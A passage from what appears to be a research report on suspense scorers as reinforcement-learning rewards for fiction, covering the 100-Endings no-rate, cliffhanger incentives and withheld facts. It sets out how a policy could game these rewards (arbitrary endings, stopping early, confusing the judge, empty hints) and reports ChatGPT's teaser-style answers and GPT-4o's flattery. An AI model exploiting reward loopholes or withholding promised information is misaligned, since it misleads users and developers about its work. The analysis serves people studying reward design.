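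Wilmot and Keller themselves suspected that the model had no real grasp of events and was responding to the wording that accompanies dramatic changes. If so, the measure shares a weakness with direct ratings. It also sets no limit on a story's total suspense, because it doesn't predict how the story will end. Judging from the formula, a policy could probably keep the score high by repeatedly stopping at points where anything might follow, such as a hand on a door handle, and then continuing with something dull.

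### How 100-Endings works

Sui and colleagues predict the ending itself. Their metric, 100-Endings, works as follows:

1. A program splits the story into sentences and stops after each one, from 10% to 99% of the way through. It doesn't stop after sentences of fewer than ten words.
2. At each stop, the language model Qwen3-32B reads the story so far and describes how it will end. It does this 100 times independently, at a temperature of 1.2, a setting that makes the predictions vary more than usual.
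3. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, acts as the judge. It compares each prediction with the rest of the real story, up to 2,000 words, and answers yes if they match and no if they don't.
4. The program calculates the share of predictions that failed.

This share is the no-rate. At position i,

no-rate(i) = (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_100) / 100

where n_j is 1 if prediction j fails to match and 0 if it matches. The mean no-rate averages this over all the stops in a story, and the late no-rate uses only the stops from 80% onwards. The results are very stable. When Sui and colleagues scored the same 32 stories four times with fresh predictions, the average mean no-rate varied by only about 0.001.

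The no-rate is closely related to Ely and colleagues' measure of uncertainty only if the forecaster's probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Suppose the forecaster gives the brother a 90% chance of surviving. About 10% of the predictions fail if he survives, and about 90% fail if he drowns. If nine in ten stories like this end in survival, the average no-rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. For a 50-50 question, it is 0.5. Ely and colleagues' formula gives the same figures for the uncertainty remaining at that point.

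The condition is that the forecaster's probabilities match how often each ending occurs. A policy can break it by always choosing the unlikely ending. If the brother always drowns, the no-rate on the 90-10 question is 0.9, far above the 0.5 for a truly open question. The metric thus gives its highest scores when the forecaster is confident and wrong. This rewards surprise, but a reader who feels sure that the brother is safe isn't in much suspense.

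### What the no-rate found in stories

Sui and colleagues compared *New Yorker* fiction with two collections of amateur stories and with stories by the ten leading models on EQ-Bench.

| Stories | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 78.6 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur) | 0.693 | 0.311 | 60.9 |
| StoryStar (amateur) | 0.656 | 0.375 | 45.8 |
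| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81.9 |

The models came first on EQ-Bench and last on both no-rates. Eight of EQ-Bench's 22 criteria relate to tension, including reader engagement and predictability, though none measures it directly. The models also led on those eight alone, scoring 80.8 to *The New Yorker*'s 78.4.

The late no-rate separates the groups most clearly. By the last fifth of a model's story, nearly four in five predictions are correct, while most predictions about a *New Yorker* story still fail. The models' stories were much shorter, but when Sui and colleagues compared stories of similar length, *The New Yorker* still had the highest late no-rate and the models the lowest.

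A story that is hard to predict near its end may be tense, but it may also have an oblique ending, or one that depends on something the forecaster treats as unimportant. The comparison shows that the metric can separate these groups, but not that readers found the *New Yorker* stories more suspenseful, because no readers were surveyed.

Sui and colleagues did ask readers about six other stories, all written by models and chosen to cover a wide range of no-rates. Five humanities academics rated how well each story kept up its tension, from 1 to 5. Their average ratings put 11 of the 15 pairs of stories in the same order as the mean no-rate, including the five pairs with the largest differences. The rank correlation was 0.66, but with only six stories the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.50 to 1.00, which is too wide to show whether the no-rate tracks readers' ratings.

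The two stories with the highest no-rates scored almost the same, 0.865 and 0.858, but readers rated them 2.6 and 4.8. The story with the lowest no-rate, 0.449, got 2.4, so it seemed about as tense as the story with the highest no-rate. Readers were also told not to rate "suspense in the thriller sense", so even a strong correlation would not have shown whether the no-rate measures the kind of suspense a thriller needs.

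### How strict was the judge?

Every no-rate depends on what counts as a match, and Sui and colleagues describe the judge's standard in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the judge followed a strict standard, under which a vague similarity of theme was not enough. Under the lenient instructions in the appendix, the judge should accept a prediction if it involves the same characters, similar events or a matching emotional arc, and reject it only if it describes a fundamentally different outcome.

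The two accounts also differ on whether the judge was given all 100 predictions at once or, as the appendix describes, one at a time. The appendix is probably right, because it lists a limit of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) for the judge's answer, which is too short for 100 verdicts.

Whether the judge was strict or lenient is harder to determine. Three of the academics checked 600 predictions under strict instructions, and where two of them agreed, the judge gave the same answer 68.3% of the time. Sui and colleagues also estimated the no-rate with human verdicts in place of the judge's. It stayed at 0.67 for ordinary model stories and fell from 0.69 to 0.58 for stories written from a detailed plan. A lenient judge should accept more predictions than strict readers do, so these estimates suggest the judge was strict, but a small model applying lenient instructions badly could also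 have produced them. No released code appears to settle the question.

A developer who rebuilds the metric therefore needs to score a set of human stories with the same judge and use those scores as the reference. A different prompt will produce different numbers, so the developer should not treat 0.765 as the score of professional fiction.

The human check also showed that the judge agreed with people least in the last third of the stories, where people agreed with one another most. This weakness matters more for a reward because the late no-rate, which clearly separates professional fiction from model fiction, relies on the judge's least reliable verdicts.

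The stories written from a plan show how this could mislead a developer. Sui and colleagues had models decide in advance what each scene would reveal or withhold. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the mean no-rate from 0.606 to 0.749 and the late no-rate from 0.137 to 0.340, so planning can raise the score without any training against it. But when people checked a sample, their verdicts gave the planned stories a lower no-rate than the ordinary ones. Sui and colleagues regard this result, which is based on only six stories, as a reason for caution. One possible explanation they offer is that the judge rejected correct predictions because surface details differed.

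### Arbitrary endings and early stops

How a policy would exploit 100-Endings is an inference from the metric's definition, but two methods follow fairly directly.

The simplest is an arbitrary ending. Here is one for the reservoir story:

> They were thirty metres from the bank when the siren went. Ines put down her pencil. The committee wanted a shorter report on the price of copper, and she had never had a brother.

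Almost no forecaster would predict a report on copper after any earlier sentence, so the no-rate would be close to 1 throughout. The judge's strictness would make little difference, because the report is so different from the outcomes forecasters would predict. The original story would score much lower because many predictions would describe something like the rescue.

Because the judge reads everything that remains of the story, early predictions of a rescue would still match if the policy kept the rescue and added the copper report after it. To raise the score at every position, the policy has to replace the payoff that readers were waiting for with something irrelevant.

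The other method is to end the story early. Suppose a story has six stops with no-rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, for a mean of 0.6. The last two are low because the outcome has become clear. If the policy cuts the part of the story with those two stops and the other values stay the same, the mean rises to 0.8. The final value, which largely determines the late no-rate, rises from 0.1 to 0.7.

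The other values might change, because the judge now compares the predictions with a shorter text. If the crossing ends at the scream, a prediction that the boy falls in and Ines rescues him describes events that never happen. A strict judge would reject it, which would raise the score further. A lenient judge might accept it because the characters and the danger are the same, which would reduce the reward for stopping early. So a developer who makes the judge stricter to get more exact matches may also increase the reward for cliffhangers.

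A smaller loophole is that the program counts any answer other than yes as a no, so a passage that confuses the judge could raise the no-rate even if the forecaster predicted it correctly.

The computing time needed for scoring may limit how often a policy can try any of this. The metric takes about three minutes of GPU time per story, so scoring the 102,400 stories in a run like that of Baldo and colleagues would take roughly 5,000 GPU-hours. A developer would probably use fewer predictions and fewer stops, which would make the scores noisier. Sui and colleagues tested the metric only on stories of up to 5,000 words, and they expect it to fail on novels, whose endings are almost impossible to predict from the opening chapters.

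They also say that a high score is not enough, because unpredictability is necessary for tension but not sufficient, and write that "tension without stakes, investment, or logic is simply chaos". They recommend using the metric alongside general benchmarks of writing quality and say that separating compelling stories from erratic ones remains an open problem.

Researchers disagree about whether suspense requires unpredictability. Wilmot and Keller cite research in which readers still felt suspense on a second reading, when they knew the outcome. They also point to *Romeo and Juliet*, which reveals in its prologue that the lovers will die. A forecaster that reads the prologue will predict the deaths correctly from the first scene, so the play will get a low no-rate. A policy trained on the metric would learn never to reveal the ending at the start of a story.

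## Recognizing cliffhangers and threads that are never resolved

Scorers that rate tension directly and scorers that predict the outcome both tend to give a story's resolution a low score. That low score is correct, but it causes a problem when a developer combines the scores for separate passages into one reward.

### Why stopping early pays

Suppose a scorer rates each passage of a story from 0 to 10. The table gives invented scores for a story that resolves its threat, a story that moves from one cliffhanger to the next, and the first story again without its last passage.

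| Passage | Resolved story | Constant cliffhangers | Resolved story, last passage deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | none |
| Mean | 6.25 | 7.75 | 7.67 |
| Total | 25 | 31 | 23 |

The resolved story peaks higher than the one with constant cliffhangers, but its mean score is 1.5 points lower. Both stories total 23 points after three passages, so the whole difference in means comes from the ending.

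Deleting that ending closes most of the gap. If a story has n passages with a mean score of m, deleting a passage that scores x changes the mean by

(m − x) / (n − 1)

Here the gain is (6.25 − 2) / 3, or about 1.42. A 40-passage story with the same mean and ending would gain only 0.11, so deleting the ending raises the mean more in short texts.

Adding up the scores instead of averaging them removes the reward for deleting calm passages, because even a calm passage adds something to the total. But a length limit brings the problem back. If the story can have only four passages, replacing a resolution that scores 2 with a threat that scores 8 raises the total by 6.

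The length limit can also cut a story off mid-scene. If the developer scores the fragment as a complete story, the policy accidentally earns the reward for a cliffhanger. It can then learn to pace its stories so slowly that they reach the limit before they end.

The scoring window, meaning the stretch of text that one reward covers, can create the same incentive in a story with no length limit. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) describes training a model to plan the next chapter of a story, with a reward for that chapter alone. That reward doesn't measure suspense. If a suspense scorer replaced it, chapter three would gain points for its cliffhanger and chapter four would lose points for resolving it. A policy writing chapter four could score higher by leaving the brother in the water and starting a new threat somewhere else. Showing the scorer the earlier chapters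 wouldn't help if it still rated only the tension in chapter four.

### Which questions a story has to answer

A single cliffhanger postpones one answer, or withholds it for good if the text stops there. A serial can end every chapter on a cliffhanger and still be fair to readers if each new chapter answers the last question before raising another, so that readers wait for only one or two urgent answers at a time. Open threads accumulate when chapters raise more questions than they settle. For example, a serial that opens three threads per chapter and closes one has 40 open threads after 20 chapters. A chapter from either kind of serial could end on the same tense line.

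Which threads a story leaves open matters more than how many. In *Koordynowanie narracji filmowej z reakcjami emocjonalnymi widza*, an essay on film, the philosopher Noël Carroll (2018) distinguishes macro-questions, which span the story and concern the characters' overall prospects of success, from micro-questions, which arise from scene to scene. In the reservoir example, the macro-question is whether both children will get across alive, and one micro-question is whether Ines can persuade her brother to leave his boot.

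In *More on narrative closure*, Klauk, Köppe and Onea (2016) reconstruct Carroll's theory that readers feel a story is over when they realize it has answered its main macro-questions, along with the micro-questions they need to understand those answers. Other micro-questions can stay open.

The same paper uses a story to distinguish ending from stopping. Peter and Mary run away to marry on a cold night with wolves about. In one continuation, they fall into a frozen pond and die. In the other, they hear the wolves howl, and so does Mary's father. Each continuation is one sentence long, but only the first ends the story. A passage-level suspense scorer could easily give the second a higher score.

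A writer can still leave a macro-question unanswered on purpose. Klauk, Köppe and Onea discuss Kafka's "Give it up", in which a man who is late for his train asks a policeman the way to the station. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Readers never learn whether the man reaches the station, but the missing answer is part of what the story is about.

Carroll's distinction also helps explain why a chain of cliffhangers can be good craft. In *The nearly missed account of narrative suspense*, Köppe and Onea (2023) use the example of Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Brazilian Cat", whose hero, Marshall, is shut in with a large predatory cat. The story raises several micro-questions: whether his cousin will let him out, whether he can hold the cage door shut, and whether he is safe on top of the cage. Any of these could settle the macro-question of whether the cat will hurt him. Readers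 therefore keep thinking that the answer is about to come and keep narrowly missing it, which Köppe and Onea compare to a slot machine showing two cherries and then a lemon.

On this account, a new cliffhanger sustains suspense if it might settle a question readers already care about. An unrelated threat in every chapter doesn't bring them close to an answer in this way. Köppe and Onea add that suspense can fail, and may even annoy readers, when the signs of an approaching answer are too weak. Their evidence comes from gambling research, so the theory still needs testing on readers, but an evaluator can use it now by asking what the page after each cliffhanger could settle.

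### Wanting the next instalment and liking this one

A cliffhanger can make people want more of a story without making them enjoy it more. *Investigating Responses to Narrative Cliffhangers Using Affective Disposition Theory* (2024), by Katherine Schibler, Lindsay Hahn and Melanie Green of the University at Buffalo, reports two experiments with 202 and 273 participants. Each participant read a story that ended with the hero winning, the villain winning, or a cliffhanger.

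In both experiments, people who read the cliffhanger wanted another instalment more than people who saw the hero win. In the second experiment, they also wanted it more than people who saw the villain win. Enjoyment and suspense did not differ significantly between the cliffhanger and either resolved ending.

All three versions built up to the same climax, and readers who learned the outcome did not report significantly less suspense than those who didn't. If a scorer favours cliffhangers and gives the cut-off version a much higher score, most of the difference probably doesn't reflect what readers experienced.

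The result for enjoyment is less certain. In the University at Buffalo's *UB study finds that cliffhangers keep audiences…[to be continued]* (2023), Hahn places the enjoyment of cliffhangers "right in the middle" between good and bad endings. A lack of significant differences doesn't establish that ranking, and a larger experiment might show that readers enjoy a cliffhanger less than a victory. Brewer and Lichtenstein's readers liked the bomb story less without its last page.

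The Buffalo experiments also can't show whether the cliffhanger itself made people want more, because a victory settles the conflict and gives readers less reason to ask for another instalment. A fairer comparison would leave the story unfinished in both versions. Wirz, Ort and colleagues (2022) did this with television in *The Role of Cliffhangers in Serial Entertainment*. They showed people three or four episodes of a drama series and stopped the last one either at a cliffhanger or at a calm point, with running times that differed by no more than about four minutes. The 133 participants included a control group that watched a documentary.

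Viewers reported more suspense and distress after the cliffhanger, with an average rating of 2.23 against 1.68 for the calm stopping point. But they didn't enjoy the series more or intend more strongly to keep watching. This is almost the reverse of the Buffalo result, in which a cliffhanger increased the wish for more but not the suspense. Both results could be true if people want to continue mainly because a story is unfinished, whether or not it stops at a tense moment.

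But Wirz and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect modest effects. After participants had watched for almost three hours, the researchers asked them about continuing at some later time. A cliffhanger may have more influence on someone who can start the next episode immediately.

A smaller experiment measured both liking and wanting. Klauk, Köppe and Weskott (2016), in *Empirical Correlates of Narrative Closure*, gave 24 literature students 24 three-sentence texts. In one text, a family plans a wedding party in the garden, and it rains heavily on the day. The researchers varied the last sentence, and the students rated several statements about the text from 1 to 7. The table gives the wedding sentences as examples, with the average ratings for all 24 texts.

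| Last sentence | "I liked the end" | "I would like to know how the text continues" | "I don't have any further question" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bride's father finds another venue | 4.69 | 2.52 | 5.53 |
| The family cancels the wedding | 3.55 | 3.10 | 5.23 |
| The father promises to look for a venue | 3.76 | 4.07 | 4.14 |
| The garden is in full bloom | 2.69 | 3.39 | 2.67 |

The promise to look for a venue works like a mild cliffhanger. It made the students most eager to continue, although they liked it less than the happy resolution and more than the unhappy one. A low rating for an ending may therefore reflect bad news rather than missing information.

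The version with the garden in bloom leaves the problem unresolved. Students had the most questions after reading it, but they were less eager to continue than after the version with the father's promise, so unanswered questions can fail to interest readers. These texts were also too short to be very interesting, and the students gave the researchers advice on writing better stories.

The difference between liking and wanting matters if a developer rewards each chapter based on whether people go on to the next. Fong, Gui and Yang studied that choice with 263 readers in *Modeling Story Expectations* (2024). Each person read two chapters of each of two stories, rated the emotional energy of each chapter from 1 to 5 and said how much they expected from the next. They could then choose whether to read a third chapter.

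For each additional point of energy that people expected, the percentage who chose to read on was 7.5 points higher. Once the researchers controlled for these expectations, the energy of the chapter people had just read made no significant difference. Other features of the stories may explain part of this correlation, but it still suggests that a continuation reward would mostly measure what a chapter leads readers to expect. The policy would receive the reward before readers found out whether the next chapter met their expectations, much as a chatbot can get another message with a teaser line.

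### Planning cliffhangers along with their answers

Writers of serials have good reason to end chapters on cliffhangers, because a serial has to bring its readers back. When Charles Dickens published *The Old Curiosity Shop* in instalments, readers reportedly waited on the docks in New York for the ship carrying the next one, according to the University at Buffalo. A reward that penalized every tense chapter ending would therefore train the policy to write worse serials.

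*MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system can plan cliffhangers together with their answers. The system uses an existing language model to plan, write and revise stories, and an extension adapts it to serials. Before each chapter, it prepares a card specifying the chapter's closing hook. The hook can rely on suspense, a reversal, emotional charge or new information, so a chapter can end strongly without anyone in danger. A review step then compares the finished ending with the card.

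The system also plans when tension should fall. Three to five chapters form a small three-act arc, and each volume completes its own arc. The series plan sets a direction but no distant climax. In Carroll's terms, a volume's macro-question needs an answer within that volume, while a question that spans the series can stay open much longer.

MUSE keeps a ledger of the story's threads, which are its mysteries, promises and foreshadowing. The ledger records when the story opens, advances and resolves each thread. Each has a deadline for its resolution, and the system treats an overdue thread as abandoned. A second ledger records facts about the story's world, including who knows each secret in a given chapter. The model receives both ledgers before it writes, and the system checks them again afterwards.

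This design is sensible but has little evidence behind it so far. Ma and colleagues report no scores for the serial extension, and they evaluated MUSE's other stories only with automatic measures. They also didn't train a model against the ledger. If a developer did, the model might learn to record payoffs that no reader would recognize.

### Signs that a reader can check

A person judging a trained model's stories can keep a simpler tally by hand. After each chapter, they list the threads it opened, cross out the ones it resolved and count those still open. Here are invented counts for two serials that end every chapter on a cliffhanger.

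| Chapter | Serial A: opened | Closed | Left open | Serial B: opened | Closed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

After one chapter, Serial A has more open threads than Serial B. An opening chapter has to raise questions, so this isn't a fault. By the fourth chapter, Serial A has one open thread, its latest cliffhanger, and Serial B has eight. If Serial B is only four chapters long, it has almost certainly abandoned some of them.

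The reader should also note how long each thread has been open. A micro-question left unanswered for several chapters is a warning sign, but a macro-question may have to wait until the end. An average waiting time can mislead because it leaves out unanswered threads. Serial B opened and closed its only resolved thread in chapter three, so its average wait is zero chapters, the best possible result, even though eight other threads remain unanswered. The reader should therefore record the ages of unanswered threads in a separate column.

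*Lost in Stories* (2026), which presents a test of consistency in long stories, lists signs that a story has abandoned a thread: an important object or mystery never comes up again, a character's goal vanishes, a promised revelation or confrontation never happens, or a significant relationship or conflict drops out of the story.

The ledger should record that a thread has advanced only when a chapter rules out a possible answer or makes one more likely, not when it just mentions the thread again. For example, Ines might touch a locked drawer in every chapter without the reader getting any closer to knowing what is inside.

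The scoring guide in *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a paper on interactive fiction, makes an exception for threads left open on purpose. It also says that evaluators should not conclude much from an absence of errors in a very short piece, and should judge errors in a long one against the number of threads it contains. Counts of unresolved threads are therefore more useful per chapter than as totals.

Abandoned threads alone don't prove that a model is exploiting its reward, because language models frequently leave setups without payoffs anyway (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*). The reader also needs to know how many threads the same model left unresolved on the same prompts before it was trained on the suspense reward. If that number grows as the suspense score rises, the reward is the likely cause.

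The most revealing place to look is the start of the next chapter. Suppose chapter one ends when the siren sounds and the children are thirty metres from the bank. Chapter two might begin like this:

> She got the scarf to him before the water reached his shoulders. Her watch had stopped when she lay down on the ice, at six minutes to four. Somebody had opened the sluices early.

Or it might begin like this:

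> A stranger's coat hung on the hook by the door. One sleeve was wet with blood, and whoever owned it was coming up the stairs.

Both openings raise a new question. The first also tells readers that Ines reached her brother in time, and its new question follows from the old one. The second doesn't say what happened to him on the ice. A scorer given only chapter two could easily prefer the second opening, but anyone who has read chapter one will wonder where her brother is. Chapter two may still return to him, so the reader should finish it before recording the thread as dropped. If the model has written only one chapter, the reader should ask it for another.

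After the last chapter, the reader goes back to the macro-questions and looks for the passage that answers each one. If a question has no answer, the reader has to decide whether leaving it open adds anything to the story, as it does in Kafka's. Leaving the boy's fate unknown adds nothing to a story about getting him across the ice, but it lets the policy avoid writing a page that would score 2.

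## Recognizing facts withheld without purpose

Some story threads are never resolved because no answer exists. For example, a story may mention a terrible secret when neither the text nor any plan behind it establishes what the secret is. Good mysteries also withhold information at first, so an evaluator has to work out what the story is withholding and what readers gain from it.

### Four ways to keep a fact back

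Each row of this table withholds something different in the reservoir story.

| Who knows what | Example | What readers are likely to feel |
|---|---|---|
| Readers know of a danger that the character doesn't | The sluices will open ten minutes early, and Ines thinks she has until four | Suspense |
| Readers know the question but not the answer | Somebody opened the sluices early, and the story doesn't yet say who | Curiosity |
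| Readers don't know that anything is missing | Ines's watch is slow, and she finds out only when she gets home | Surprise |
| The text hints at a fact that nobody has settled | Ines has never told anyone what happened at the reservoir, and the story never returns to it | Curiosity, then disappointment |

The film director Alfred Hitchcock gave the best-known example of the first kind in his interviews with François Truffaut. Two people are chatting at a table with a bomb underneath. If the audience doesn't know about the bomb, it watches an ordinary conversation and then gets fifteen seconds of surprise. If the audience has seen an anarchist plant the bomb, knows it will explode at one o'clock, and can see a clock showing a quarter to one, the same conversation provides fifteen minutes of suspense. Hitchcock concluded that a director should inform the audience whenever possible, except when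 a twist is the high point of the story.

Ely and colleagues' formulas give the same result. An audience that has never thought of a bomb sees almost no chance of an explosion and doesn't expect that belief to change, so suspense is close to zero. When the bomb explodes, the belief jumps from about 0 to 1, the largest possible surprise. Once the audience knows about the bomb, anything that keeps the two people at the table or gets them out of their chairs could change the odds, which creates suspense.

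*Creating Suspenseful Stories* (Xie and Riedl, 2024) draws on a psychological theory by Gerrig and Bernardo that helps explain why disclosure works. Readers try to solve the character's problem and feel suspense as the ways out become fewer or less likely to succeed. They can't look for a solution without knowing what the problem is. The disclosed fact also has to matter to the character's chances, so telling readers where Ines bought her scarf would not help.

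In Hitchcock's example of a bomb under a table, the characters say the same words whether or not the audience knows about the bomb, so a judge model that relies on local cues will detect little tension in either version.

### What readers made of clues and explanations

Xie and Riedl also tested disclosure on generated stories. Their system had ChatGPT, running a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023, invent a protagonist, a goal and a disaster that would follow if the protagonist failed. The model proposed an action and a reason it would fail, then another action that took that failure into account, and repeated this until a final action succeeded. In their example, a spy called Max Sterling plants surveillance devices at a meeting of terrorists, but a double agent in Max's agency tips off the terrorists.

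The system could plant small clues that the plan would fail, and it could explain why the plan fails either before or after the action. If readers hear about the double agent first, they watch Max carry out a plan they know will fail. Xie and Riedl tested each choice with 90 participants and 30 pairs of stories, asking which story in each pair was more suspenseful.

| Comparison | First version | Second version | Tie |
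|---|---|---|---|
| With clues or without | 57.9% | 10.9% | 31.2% |
| Failure explained beforehand or afterwards | 42.1% | 36.3% | 21.6% |

Excluding ties, 84% of the choices favoured the stories with the clues. In the separate comparison for explaining the failure beforehand, only 54% favoured the stories with the explanation, and that difference was not statistically significant.

The second result gives Hitchcock's rule less support than one might expect, but the comparison differed somewhat from his. He compared an audience that knew about the bomb with one that had no idea anything was wrong. Max's plans keep failing, so readers may well expect the next failure even if nobody explains it in advance.

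The system in this experiment chose the reason for each failure before it wrote the chapter, so each clue pointed to a fact the story would supply. The 57.9% is therefore not evidence that vague foreboding works, and nobody appears to have asked readers to compare clues like these with hints that lead nowhere.

### When a hidden fact makes a good twist

A twist depends on hiding a fact completely, so the evaluator has to judge it by what happens when the fact comes out. In *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models*, Bissell, Paulin and Piper (2025) cut 30 amateur mystery stories just before the author began to answer the central question. They collected four endings for each story: the author's own, two by GPT-4o with different prompts, and one by the small model Phi-3-mini. Four undergraduates rated the 120 endings from 1 to 5 on six criteria and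 picked the most and least surprising ending for each story.

The table shows how one extra point on each criterion changed the odds that a student would pick an ending as the most surprising. A ratio of 1.42 means the odds rose by 42%.

| Criterion | Odds ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The ending reveals an earlier event that caused the mystery | 1.42 | Yes |
| Looking back, the story has no loose ends or contradictions | 1.33 | Yes |
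| The ending matters to the protagonist | 1.30 | No |
| The ending contradicts a fixed fact of the story's world | 1.05 | No |
| The ending is good for the protagonist | 0.77 | Yes |
| A typical reader could have predicted the ending | 0.61 | Yes |

(Bissell and colleagues write that an extra point of predictability lowers the odds by 60%, but a ratio of 0.61 means a fall of 39%.)

The students were picking the most surprising ending, so their choices, though labelled reader preferences, don't show which endings people enjoy most. Four students are also a small panel. Even so, the first two rows are useful for judging a policy's twists. In the arbitrary ending to the reservoir story, a copper report replaces the rescue. That would be very hard to predict, but it explains nothing and leaves a boy on the ice. An evaluator who asks only whether an ending was unexpected would miss both faults.

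One of the mysteries shows the difference. A British agent has been following a KGB spy who wears a red scarf. After learning of the spy's murder, the agent notices a red scarf in a colleague's car. In the human author's ending, the colleague also works for the KGB and killed the spy for defecting. In GPT-4o's ending, the spy is alive, and she and the agent have apparently known each other all along.

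Bissell and colleagues found that GPT-4o often added backstory that didn't fit what came before. The task was difficult because it had to invent an answer to fit clues that somebody else had already planted. A policy creates the same difficulty for itself when it hints at a secret in chapter one but doesn't choose the secret until chapter nine.

### Why an empty hint can score well

Scorers based on forecasts can reward an unsettled secret because it keeps the predictions spread out. Suppose Ines has a locked drawer, and a forecaster thinks it equally likely to hold a letter, a key, a photograph or a gun. Each possibility has a probability p of 0.25. Adding up p(1 − p), the measure of uncertainty used earlier, over all four gives

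4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75

Suppose a scorer averages this uncertainty over ten points in the story. If Ines opens the drawer just before the eighth point, the uncertainty is 0.75 at the first seven points and zero at the last three, so the average is 0.525. If she never opens it, the average stays at 0.75, so the story with no answer scores higher.

Ely and colleagues' total would do the opposite. It counts the uncertainty that a story removes, so the opened drawer earns 0.75 and the locked one earns nothing. But if the forecast changes every time Ines glances at the drawer, the policy would still earn reward for each glance. The no-rate, the share of predicted endings that fail to match the real one, can also mislead here, because a prediction that says what is in the drawer may fail only because the real ending never reveals it.

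The hint's wording may raise direct ratings, as urgent language can, because phrases such as "what she had seen that night" are common in suspenseful fiction.

The closest test of whether scorers reward vagueness used answers to research questions rather than stories. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to replace a few specific claims with many general ones. They then collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs. On average, four reward models disagreed with the majority human judgement more than half the time. Three judge models, including GPT-4o, also favoured the vague answers more than people did.

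Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may attract fewer penalties in the training data because they are harder to prove false. A vague hint has the same advantage in a story. "Something was wrong with the house" can't contradict a later chapter, but "the cellar door had no handle on the inside" can. However, vagueness is a fault in an answer to a research question, while a mystery needs some of it. The experiment makes it more plausible that story scorers overrate empty hints, but doesn't measure how often they do.

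### Hinting at a secret that doesn't exist

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can hint at a secret before choosing one. The words "Ines had never told anyone" are a likely continuation of many stories, whether or not the model has chosen what she is hiding. This is an inference from how the models work. Nobody appears to have tested it directly in fiction, and the best indirect evidence comes from word games.

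In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had four models act as host. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked about five candidates that fitted the letters so far, including the revealed word, one at a time. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the other four.

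Reasoning models can pick a word in their hidden reasoning, but ordinary chat systems discard that reasoning after each turn. When Baldelli and colleagues also discarded it, the models passed in only 2% to 12% of games, compared with 82% to 98% when they kept it. Without the reasoning, one of the larger models often played along by confirming whichever candidates seemed plausible.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a host with no private memory can't reliably play the game. Suppose the visible letters are _A_E, which fits both CAKE and GAME, and the player guesses K. The host must say yes if it chose CAKE and no if it chose GAME. But a model with access only to the conversation has the same information in both cases, so it can't determine which answer is right.

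*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) describes a similar failure in ChatGPT when it hosts a number-guessing game. A player can spend the whole game trying to guess a number that never existed. Readers of a mystery whose solution was never decided are in much the same position, except that nobody asks the author to reveal the solution at the end.

A serial is the closest parallel in fiction. If the model sees only the published chapters when it writes the next one, it has to guess what its earlier hints meant. A model that plans the whole story and can read the plan while writing may well have decided what it is withholding. In the Hangman tests, a short private note that the system updated every turn raised the pass rate to between 76% and 100%, so a story system could keep its secrets in a similar note.

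Human authors also plant hints before they know the answer. Once they decide, they can revise chapter one, unless the story is a serial and readers already have that chapter. In either case, the evaluator should judge whether the finished story settles the fact, since readers never see when the author chose it.

### ChatGPT's teaser endings

Vague withholding also appeared outside fiction in March 2026, when ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot was ending answers with teasers. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about a wolf cut, a layered haircut, that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut, without naming the mistake. Another answer offered to reveal a life-changing hack that would take three minutes. Some users said that when they asked for the promised information, it didn't exist or never came.

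On 16 March, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", such as "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…" (*ChatGPT — Release Notes*, 2026). OpenAI didn't say why the model had been using such phrases.

The cause of the teasers in training is not established. MediaCat UK speculated that OpenAI wanted to keep people chatting because that would attract advertisers. It also guessed that testers had asked more follow-up questions after teasers, which led ChatGPT to use them more often. That would be reward hacking, but MediaCat UK offered no evidence for it, and OpenAI didn't respond to its request for comment. The article also linked the teasers to the release of GPT-5.4 and its ability to handle longer tasks, although the model OpenAI changed was GPT-5.3 Instant.

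In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that its goal isn't to hold people's attention, and that it cares more about whether they did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. When it began testing advertisements in February 2026, it said that ChatGPT's answers were independent of the ads and optimized for helpfulness.

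These statements describe OpenAI's aims, but a reward can encourage behaviour that its developer didn't intend. OpenAI had acknowledged something similar a year earlier, after withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes its explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI gave no such explanation for the teasers. The episode therefore shows that a deployed model can learn to withhold information in this way, but it doesn't show which reward, if any, caused this.

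### Inserting the missing fact

If the chatbot can name the mistake in the haircut teaser, doing so makes the answer more useful. An evaluator can test a story in a similar way by stating the withheld fact in one plain sentence before the hint and checking whether the scene's suspense rises, falls or stays the same.

Consider this scene from a longer version of the reservoir story:

> The keeper stood at the window of the dam house with the telephone in his hand. There was something he should have told those children. He put the telephone down and watched them step onto the ice.

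Whether the hint is a good one depends on what the rest of the story establishes, so readers can't judge it from the scene alone. The table lists four possibilities.

| Fact established later | Sentence to insert | Likely effect | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
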